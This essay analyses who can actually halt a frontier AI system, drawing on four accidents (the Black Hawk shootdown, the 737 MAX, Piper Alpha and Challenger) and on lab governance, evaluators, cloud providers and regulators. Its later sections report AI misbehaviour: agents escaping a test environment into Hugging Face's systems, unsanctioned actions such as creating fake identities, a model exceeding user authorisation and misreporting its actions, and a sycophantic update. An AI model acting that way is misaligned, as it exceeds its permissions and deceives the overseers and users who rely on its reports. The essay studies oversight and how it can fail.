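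The controllers had divided the work so that nobody was looking after the helicopters. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* describes how the controller for flights to and from the zone kept responsibility for the Black Hawks after they entered it, so the controller for the zone did not know they were there. The surveillance crew later said they were responsible only for the area south of the zone, but other controllers thought surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Two experienced advisers were aboard to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping.

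The general who commanded the whole task force also believed that coordination was working. The general flew with an F-16 squadron whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules, and assumed that the F-15 pilots received them too. But the F-16 pilots had the schedules because the head of their squadron had made a special effort to get them. The F-15 pilots did not have them, so the general's assumption was a belief gap.

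In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". One example was keeping helicopters with one controller, which saved two handovers per flight and did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone, as they usually did. Drift can create a belief gap because people elsewhere in the organisation still assume that everyone follows the written rule. More than 1,000 days of flying without a major accident had given them little reason to check.

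The pilots' motives may also have mattered. The task force commander thought they had hurried because F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and the two groups were rivals for the rare chance to shoot down an enemy. Reporting to the command officer would have slowed the F-15s down. If the commander was right, the pilots may have known who could stop them and preferred not to ask. Leveson and colleagues warn that the pilots gave their explanations while facing possible charges of negligent homicide. GAO adds that it is hard to say whether calling the command officer would have changed the outcome.

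Confusion about the command officer's powers continued after the accident. A former commander of the operation's air forces, who had left the post only days before the accident, testified that the officer had no decision-making authority. The accident board repeated this as fact, although the director of operations had told the board about personally delegating that authority. This was a belief gap in the negative direction, because the former commander underestimated another person's power to call a stop.

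### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing could have redesigned the software before selling the aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could have refused to certify the aircraft. A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how Boeing and the FAA each relied on a safeguard that did not work.

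Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted activation of the MCAS software within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Airline pilots had the authority and the switches to override the software, but they had less information and time than Boeing had assumed.

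The FAA relied on Boeing's staff for much of the certification work. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The committee found that some of these employees knew of problems but did not report them to the FAA. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals had the legal authority to insist on changes, but they did not know that Boeing had since made MCAS more powerful.

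Incentives and fear also played a part. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such employees may have known exactly what the FAA could do and still been afraid to tell it anything that would give it a reason to act.

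Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the FAA's decision after the first crash. The agency's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had undisputed authority to ground the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing revised the software, and relied on a notice reminding pilots how to respond. It overestimated what pilots could do with that warning. The crew in the second crash followed part of the procedure and still could not regain control.

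### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that night staff had restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (1990). The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that only 61 of the 226 people aboard survived. Two rescuers also died.

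Pipelines connected Piper to two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which kept producing oil after the explosion. BTW Media explains that each platform controlled its own shutdown, so Piper's manager could not order the others to stop. Their managers could stop without Piper's permission. Claymore's manager still delayed shutting down while seeking information and consulting the company's staff on shore. Cullen found both neighbouring managers poorly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

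Someone who seeks approval before using their authority to stop may be underrating their own power. The managers may also have been reluctant to bear the cost of a shutdown unless they were sure it was necessary, and we cannot tell from the delay alone which mattered more. An early shutdown would not have made Piper safe, because the pipelines already held large amounts of oil and gas. The Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the rupture of Tartan's gas line at about 22:20, some twenty minutes after the first explosion. Gas then escaped at about three tonnes per second.

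Anyone who trusted Piper's own safeguards overrated them. Occidental, the company that ran the platform, kept its diesel fire pumps on manual during diving work, despite a recommendation to change the practice. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that even if someone had started the pumps, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads. Government inspectors had missed obvious weaknesses, so their inspections could have given workers false reassurance. The inspectors worked for the energy department, which also oversaw production, and Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive.

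Occidental's management had less excuse. The blocked sprinklers were a long-standing problem, and according to Energy Voice, Cullen told a conference many years later that managers had "not accepted" several earlier reports of the potential for a disaster. Managers who knew of the fault and left it unrepaired did not share the false belief of a worker who expected this safeguard to work.

### The *Challenger* launch

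The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold would make the rings slower to seal. They advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast for launch time was 26 degrees (−3 °C).

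The Rogers Commission (1986), which investigated the Challenger accident, reconstructed the prelaunch teleconference. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the engineers' reasoning. One of the managers, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but also that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and everyone on the call had reason to know it.

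Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

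The Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This fits the incentives explanation better than the belief-gap explanation. Lund's account was slightly different. He testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the rocket would fail, and could not. People who shift the burden of proof in this way can ignore a warning even when they know who has the power to act on it.

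Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who headed the decision chain for the Challenger launch, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at Marshall, had decided not to pass them on. Marshall's director, William Lucas, knew there had been a concern but understood that the two sides had settled it, and said it was not his job to report to Aldrich. The senior officials wrongly assumed that the review process would bring them serious objections. This helped the launch go ahead, but only because people below them had already overruled the engineers.

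A separate dispute that morning came closer to each side leaving the decision to the other. Ice had formed on the launch pad, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that it might strike the vehicle. Rockwell's representatives told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight, and one of them believed Aldrich understood that the company did not support launching. Aldrich took this to mean a small added risk and noted that Rockwell had not asked NASA to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's message ambiguous but also criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof of danger. Ice did not cause the accident, but the dispute shows how a company can think it has objected when its listeners expect an objection to be more forceful.

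The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the study at the centre of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it. The shuttle's design did not allow for hot gas to erode the O-rings. When gas eroded them and the shuttle still returned safely, engineers and managers judged that amount of damage acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight.

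The Commission's evidence fits this account. After a primary seal failed in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but a Marshall manager waived it for six flights in a row. Marshall no longer classified the erosion as an anomaly, so it did not enter the log where Aldrich would have seen it. The Commission emphasised managers' failure to report, but Vaughan thought they had mostly followed the rules of an organisation whose idea of acceptable risk had shifted. Unlike practical drift, which changes what people do, the normalisation of deviance changes what they regard as dangerous. It can stop a warning from reaching someone with authority even if everyone knows who that person is.

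### How the accidents fit the rival explanations

Most of the accidents fit more than one explanation.

| Accident | False belief about others | Incentives to continue | Fear of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks | Strong evidence: several people misjudged what others knew or would do | Some: rivalry between squadrons | Little |
| 737 MAX | Strong evidence: Boeing overrated pilots, and the FAA overrated Boeing's reporting | Strong: cost of pilot training | Some: survey of Boeing staff |
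| Piper Alpha | Some: faulty safeguards and weak inspections | Possible: cost of a shutdown | Little |
| *Challenger* | Some: senior officials expected to hear of serious problems | Strong: pressure from a major customer | Little: two engineers objected openly |

The table has no column for the correct belief that no party can stop alone, because that belief explains none of these accidents. The FAA could ground an aircraft and Thiokol could withhold its approval without waiting for anyone else to do the same. The accidents are therefore more useful for understanding how a lab might fail to halt its own system than why several labs might continue a race.

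The people involved mostly overestimated what others knew or how quickly others could react, or wrongly believed that equipment worked. They were rarely wrong about who had formal authority. A survey that asked AI staff only who has the right to halt a model could therefore miss the kinds of mistakes that mattered most in these accidents.

### Hindsight and selection

All four cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often misplaced reliance leads to disaster. The coalition crews in the Iraq operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, presumably while taking many of the same shortcuts. Shuttles had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. Investigators also seldom examine days when someone noticed the confusion and sorted it out. An investigator who studied only successful missions might find the same overlapping duties and praise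 them as flexibility.

Hindsight makes the decisive warning easier to recognise than it was at the time. Thiokol's engineers admitted they could not quantify their concern, and the boosters had also leaked soot past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. Witnesses also have reasons to reshape their memories. Officials who say they would have cancelled a launch if they had known are probably sincere, but nobody can test the claim. And "I thought someone else was handling it" is a less damaging admission than "I knew and did nothing", so witnesses may report more false beliefs than they held.

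### Organisations whose overlapping checks work

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, are more hopeful about shared responsibility. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began observing aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, where they found that people routinely caught one another's mistakes. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) summarises their distinction between duplication, where two units do the same job, and overlap, where their jobs partly coincide. In both cases, if one unit fails, the other can take over some or all of its work.

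The AWACS had plenty of overlap, so overlap alone is evidently not enough to prevent an accident. On the carriers that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described in 1987, crews trained constantly and checked one another aloud over several radio channels. Even junior sailors could suspend flight operations if they saw a danger. In busy periods, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Roberts added in 1993 that crew members paid close attention to how their work fitted into everyone else's. These organisations also put safety ahead of output and understood their equipment extremely well.

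The AWACS crew on duty during the helicopter shootdown met few of these conditions. It was their first day working together, and they had completed only one of the two required simulator sessions, with some members missing. The helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies, so the helicopter pilots could not hear the conversation about shooting them down. Within a day of the accident, commanders began adding helicopter flight times to the daily orders and ordering other changes, including radios that let helicopter and fighter pilots talk to each other. The Air Force later retrained all its AWACS crews. These changes gave people more accurate information about one another rather than just adding another person to watch.

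Bakx tested the optimistic view on a small scale by observing a European unit of two-pilot Apache attack helicopters and interviewing six pilots and five senior staff. The pilots often corrected each other and took over tasks without being asked. But this depended on so many circumstances, including workload and experience, that Bakx advises against trusting it blindly. Shared training helps one pilot take over from the other, but it may also lead both to make the same mistake. A small study of one unit cannot show how often this happens, but it supports Sagan's warning that backups are less independent than their designers think.

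The high-reliability studies have the opposite selection problem from the accident inquiries, because researchers chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Their habits also may not work elsewhere, because an aircraft carrier's crew lives together and repeats the same operation many times a day.

### What frontier labs share with these organisations

Frontier labs have some of the features that contributed to the four accidents. They compete to release products, as Boeing did, and outsiders depend heavily on them for safety information. The connected systems that labs and deployers run are under separate management, much like the platforms around Piper Alpha. If a model behaves oddly through several releases without causing serious harm, staff may come to accept the behaviour, as NASA accepted damaged O-rings.

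The people who build, deploy and regulate frontier AI lack much of what makes overlapping checks work on an aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew learns within seconds whether a landing has succeeded, whereas a lab may not discover a harmful tendency in a model until long after release. Each new model can behave differently from the last, so experience goes out of date. Researchers also understand how these models work inside far less well than engineers understand aircraft. Lab staff, deployers and officials rarely train together for an emergency.

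A lab can usually postpone a model's release for a week without putting anyone in danger, whereas an aircraft low on fuel has to land. But the managers who launched *Challenger* could have waited too, so having time does not guarantee that people will use it. Once an AI agent is acting on live accounts, its supervisors may have no more time than the officer aboard the AWACS, who was still waiting for the pilots to ask.

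## Who can in fact stop a frontier AI system

The people in the four accidents were rarely wrong about who had formal authority. Mistakes about authority are easier to make in the AI industry, where most of the arrangements are a few years old and many are voluntary. A lab's managers can halt a model's training, testing or release, and can switch off a model that runs on the lab's servers. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market, and a cloud provider can cut off a lab's access to the computers it rents from them. Nearly every other body that oversees frontier AI can only advise or publish.

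Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Few of the powers in the table would meet that standard.

| Who | Can they order a halt? | Have they done so? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Yes | Yes: training pauses and a cancelled release in 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it advises management | – |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, it can halt a release | No publicly known case |
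| Anthropic's management | Yes | Yes: a delayed training run in 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, by electing directors | No publicly known case |
| Google's management and safety councils | Yes | No publicly known case |
| External evaluators and auditors | No, they test, advise and sometimes publish | – |
| British and American government testing institutes | No, they test, advise and sometimes publish | – |
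| Cloud providers | Yes, by suspending service | Against other customers, but not known against a frontier lab over safety |
| California and New York | No, they require disclosure and can seek fines | – |
| European Commission | Yes, on the European market | No publicly known case |

### Inside the labs

OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides. An engineer who expects the advisory group to block a bad release is overestimating its power, though a chief executive might find it awkward to ignore a written warning.

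The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, set conditions for not objecting. One was that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business, so it is under less pressure to meet sales targets. But like any board committee, it depends on managers for most of its information.

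The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leave the main decisions about training and release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board. Jared Kaplan, who became scaling officer in 2024, is one of the company's founders, so he could presumably get the chief executive's attention easily but was hardly an independent check.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).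 Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote them to stop a model or speed one up. The trust could intervene only by changing the board, which would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That might take weeks, too long to interrupt an agent that is already causing harm.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, so they could defend an expensive halt more easily than an ordinary board could. They may still be reluctant to order one. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars.

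Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust. It is part of Google, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

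All three labs have at some point promised to pause under certain conditions, but each has left itself a way to avoid pausing. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of danger before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, allowed it to either pause development or take other precautions. The companies write these rules and can change them, so a regulator relying on a promise to pause needs to check that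 it is still in force.

The power to stop a particular test can lie with staff much further down the organization. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment, and responders traced it to AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. In its account of the incident that followed, OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The staff had a chance to recommend a halt, but they did not know how serious the activity was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

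### Testers and auditors

External evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, work by agreement with the labs. They can tell a lab that its model is unsafe and, if the agreement allows it, publish their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that for most labs, an outsider who disagrees with a decision can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop it.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now also has evaluators working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They should learn about problems sooner than a tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before its release. Their right to stop a model has not changed, though someone who hears that independent evaluators now work inside the company could easily think it has.

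Government testers are in much the same position. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but ministers said when they set it up in 2023 that it was not a regulator. It depends on labs for access. Its findings can still be uncomfortable for them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models under voluntary agreements. A bad result from either institute might persuade a lab to wait, but the lab would make the decision.

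The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will add more people who can check AI systems but not block them. President Donald Trump, who prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI, signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

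Of the four, only the board committee resembles a decision owner with power over management. The auditor assesses the controls and reports its findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes the accord as Washington making industry self-regulation its official response to a series of safety failures.

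In early December the White House added deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor has examined any models.

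Voluntary schemes can become stronger. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that legislators later made it binding. For now, though, officials are mistaken if they believe the new auditors could halt a dangerous model. An employee who keeps quiet because "the auditors will catch it" is relying on auditors who may not have started work.

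### Companies that supply the computers

OpenAI and Anthropic train and run much of their AI on computers owned by cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A provider can suspend a customer that breaks its terms of service, and some have done so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over the mass surveillance of Palestinians.

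A provider would find it much harder to do the same to a frontier lab. It knows how much computing power the lab is using but usually not what a model is learning or how it behaved in recent tests, so it lacks the information to justify a halt. Cutting off the computers could also disable the lab's products for every business that depends on them. The provider would hurt its own finances too. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

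Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it could switch off the computers itself rather than rely on an outside provider to do so.

### American law

No American federal agency has a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model because it is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block both the commercial release and the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei presumably knows that the government lacks this power, since he is asking for it, so he is unlikely to believe that regulators can already stop a dangerous model.

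California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can punish a lab for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules, but the Act gives officials no power to stop a lab that openly reports a danger and carries on.

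An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down a model completely, barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and letting the attorney general seek a court order against them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill was so widely debated that some people may remember it and think California has the powers it proposed.

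New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act requires labs to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

Victims can also sue a lab for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that this liability should survive any new federal law but cannot ensure safety on its own. The prospect of paying damages gives a lab a reason to stop, which matters if the problem is a lack of incentive. But courts normally award damages after the harm has happened, so liability does not count as a power to stop a system.

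### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any regulator discussed here. The EU's AI Act imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

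This power applies only within the EU. The Commission could remove a model from sale in Paris while the company went on selling it in New York. The company might fix the model everywhere rather than lose European customers, but it wouldn't have to. The procedure is also slow compared with an AI agent. Officials have to gather evidence and hear the company's side, and before using these powers they may open a dialogue in which the company offers to make changes.

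A more serious dispute is about models that a company has not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the labs' internal testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026). One can argue the opposite, because the Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from "the development" of those models, as well as from their release and use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

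The incident that OpenAI's staff failed to recognise in June shows why the exemption's wording matters. Agents later broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that it never intended to release, which would support a claim to the exemption. But the agents acted on Hugging Face's live systems, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

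The Commission may soon have to take a position on how broad the exemption is. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only once a model reaches the market, and a lab employee who expects Brussels to halt a dangerous experiment overestimates what it can do. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, even a well-informed person could be wrong about when those powers apply.

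### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and pointed out that the board could fire him. On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to do so, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

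The board clearly had the authority to remove Altman, but it could not make its decision last. Almost everyone who would have had to carry on without him was prepared to leave, and OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. Anyone who took Altman's remark in June to describe a working safeguard had overrated the board. Altman may have overrated it too, or he may simply have wanted to reassure an audience.

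The episode leaves open whether a lab's board could stop a dangerous model. The directors removed a popular chief executive and gave little explanation. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that the board had acted within its powers. Staff also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. They might have reacted differently to an order to delay one model for a month, especially if the directors had shown them worrying test results.

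The directors may not have had such results. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The Safety and Security Committee, which did not exist in 2023, has clearer powers than the old board but has not publicly used them against management.

The letter also showed that the staff had power as a group. They had no formal right to overrule anyone, but they forced the board to give way in less than a week. They could presumably use the same threat to stop a model, if enough of them wanted to and each believed the others did too.

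### Pauses at OpenAI in 2026

Managers have had more success. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Its 2025 framework called for a halt to development at that level if adequate safeguards were not ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

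OpenAI says it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued with smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It waited longer to restart some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test, a check for unwanted behaviour, that a new model must pass before staff can use it. The test lets the company stop a model even if it never reaches a customer.

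OpenAI paused some work even though its closest rival was not doing the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. A lab can evidently pause some work without waiting for a joint agreement, at least for a few weeks.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI links its two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves an outside body ordering anyone to stop.

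OpenAI went further in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, in October. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One concerned whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

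OpenAI was able to stop Astra 6.1 because its tests had given it the information it needed, the launch was still weeks away, and the model was on its own servers. Nobody else seems to have been involved in the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects that a private business should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The outcome depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on its own tests. If it had gone ahead, no American official would have had a general power to block the launch.

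The cancellation cost OpenAI fairly little by industry standards, because the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is less clear what OpenAI would do if its next model failed the same tests when a rival was about to overtake the company.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the same November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and moved the start from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz adds that the company is prepared to extend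 it.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing research while it waits.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be true, since a company can lose much of its lead without slowing the field by more than a few days. Amodei also regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, so the delay was not an attempt to do that.

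Another of Anthropic's measures, which may have a larger effect, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

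These figures support the claim that no company can stop the race alone, but Anthropic did not need a rival's or regulator's consent to delay its own work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though no outside body could hold it to that promise.

### Beyond anyone's power

A lab that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI began removing an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, because the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI could do this because it had kept control of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves.

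A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to stop the model. Anyone can download, copy and change the weights, and run them on their own computers. In 2025, when OpenAI postponed its first open model in years, Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Samaa TV reported. The European Commission could still order a recall, and the company could take down the official download page, but neither would delete existing copies.

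Theft has the same result. If thieves took Anthropic's model weights, the company's chief executive, board and trust would keep all their authority over the model but could no longer switch off every copy. Anthropic delayed its training run mainly to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

No single company or government can halt frontier AI development everywhere. The European Commission controls access to one market, a cloud provider controls its own machines, and American states have no authority over a lab in China. Governments could agree to halt development together, but none can force all the others to do so.

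A model may therefore become impossible to stop long before any harm is visible. Suppose a company published a model's weights, believing that a regulator could recall them later. The regulator would have the authority to order a recall but no technical means of carrying it out, and the company could not undo the release.

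## Surveys of AI researchers, lab staff and officials

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists many times, but mostly about their worries, forecasts and preferred policies. No published survey appears to have asked lab staff or officials who could halt a dangerous frontier AI system. A few have come close to asking this, and one from 2022 used a method that others could adapt.

### Guessing what colleagues think

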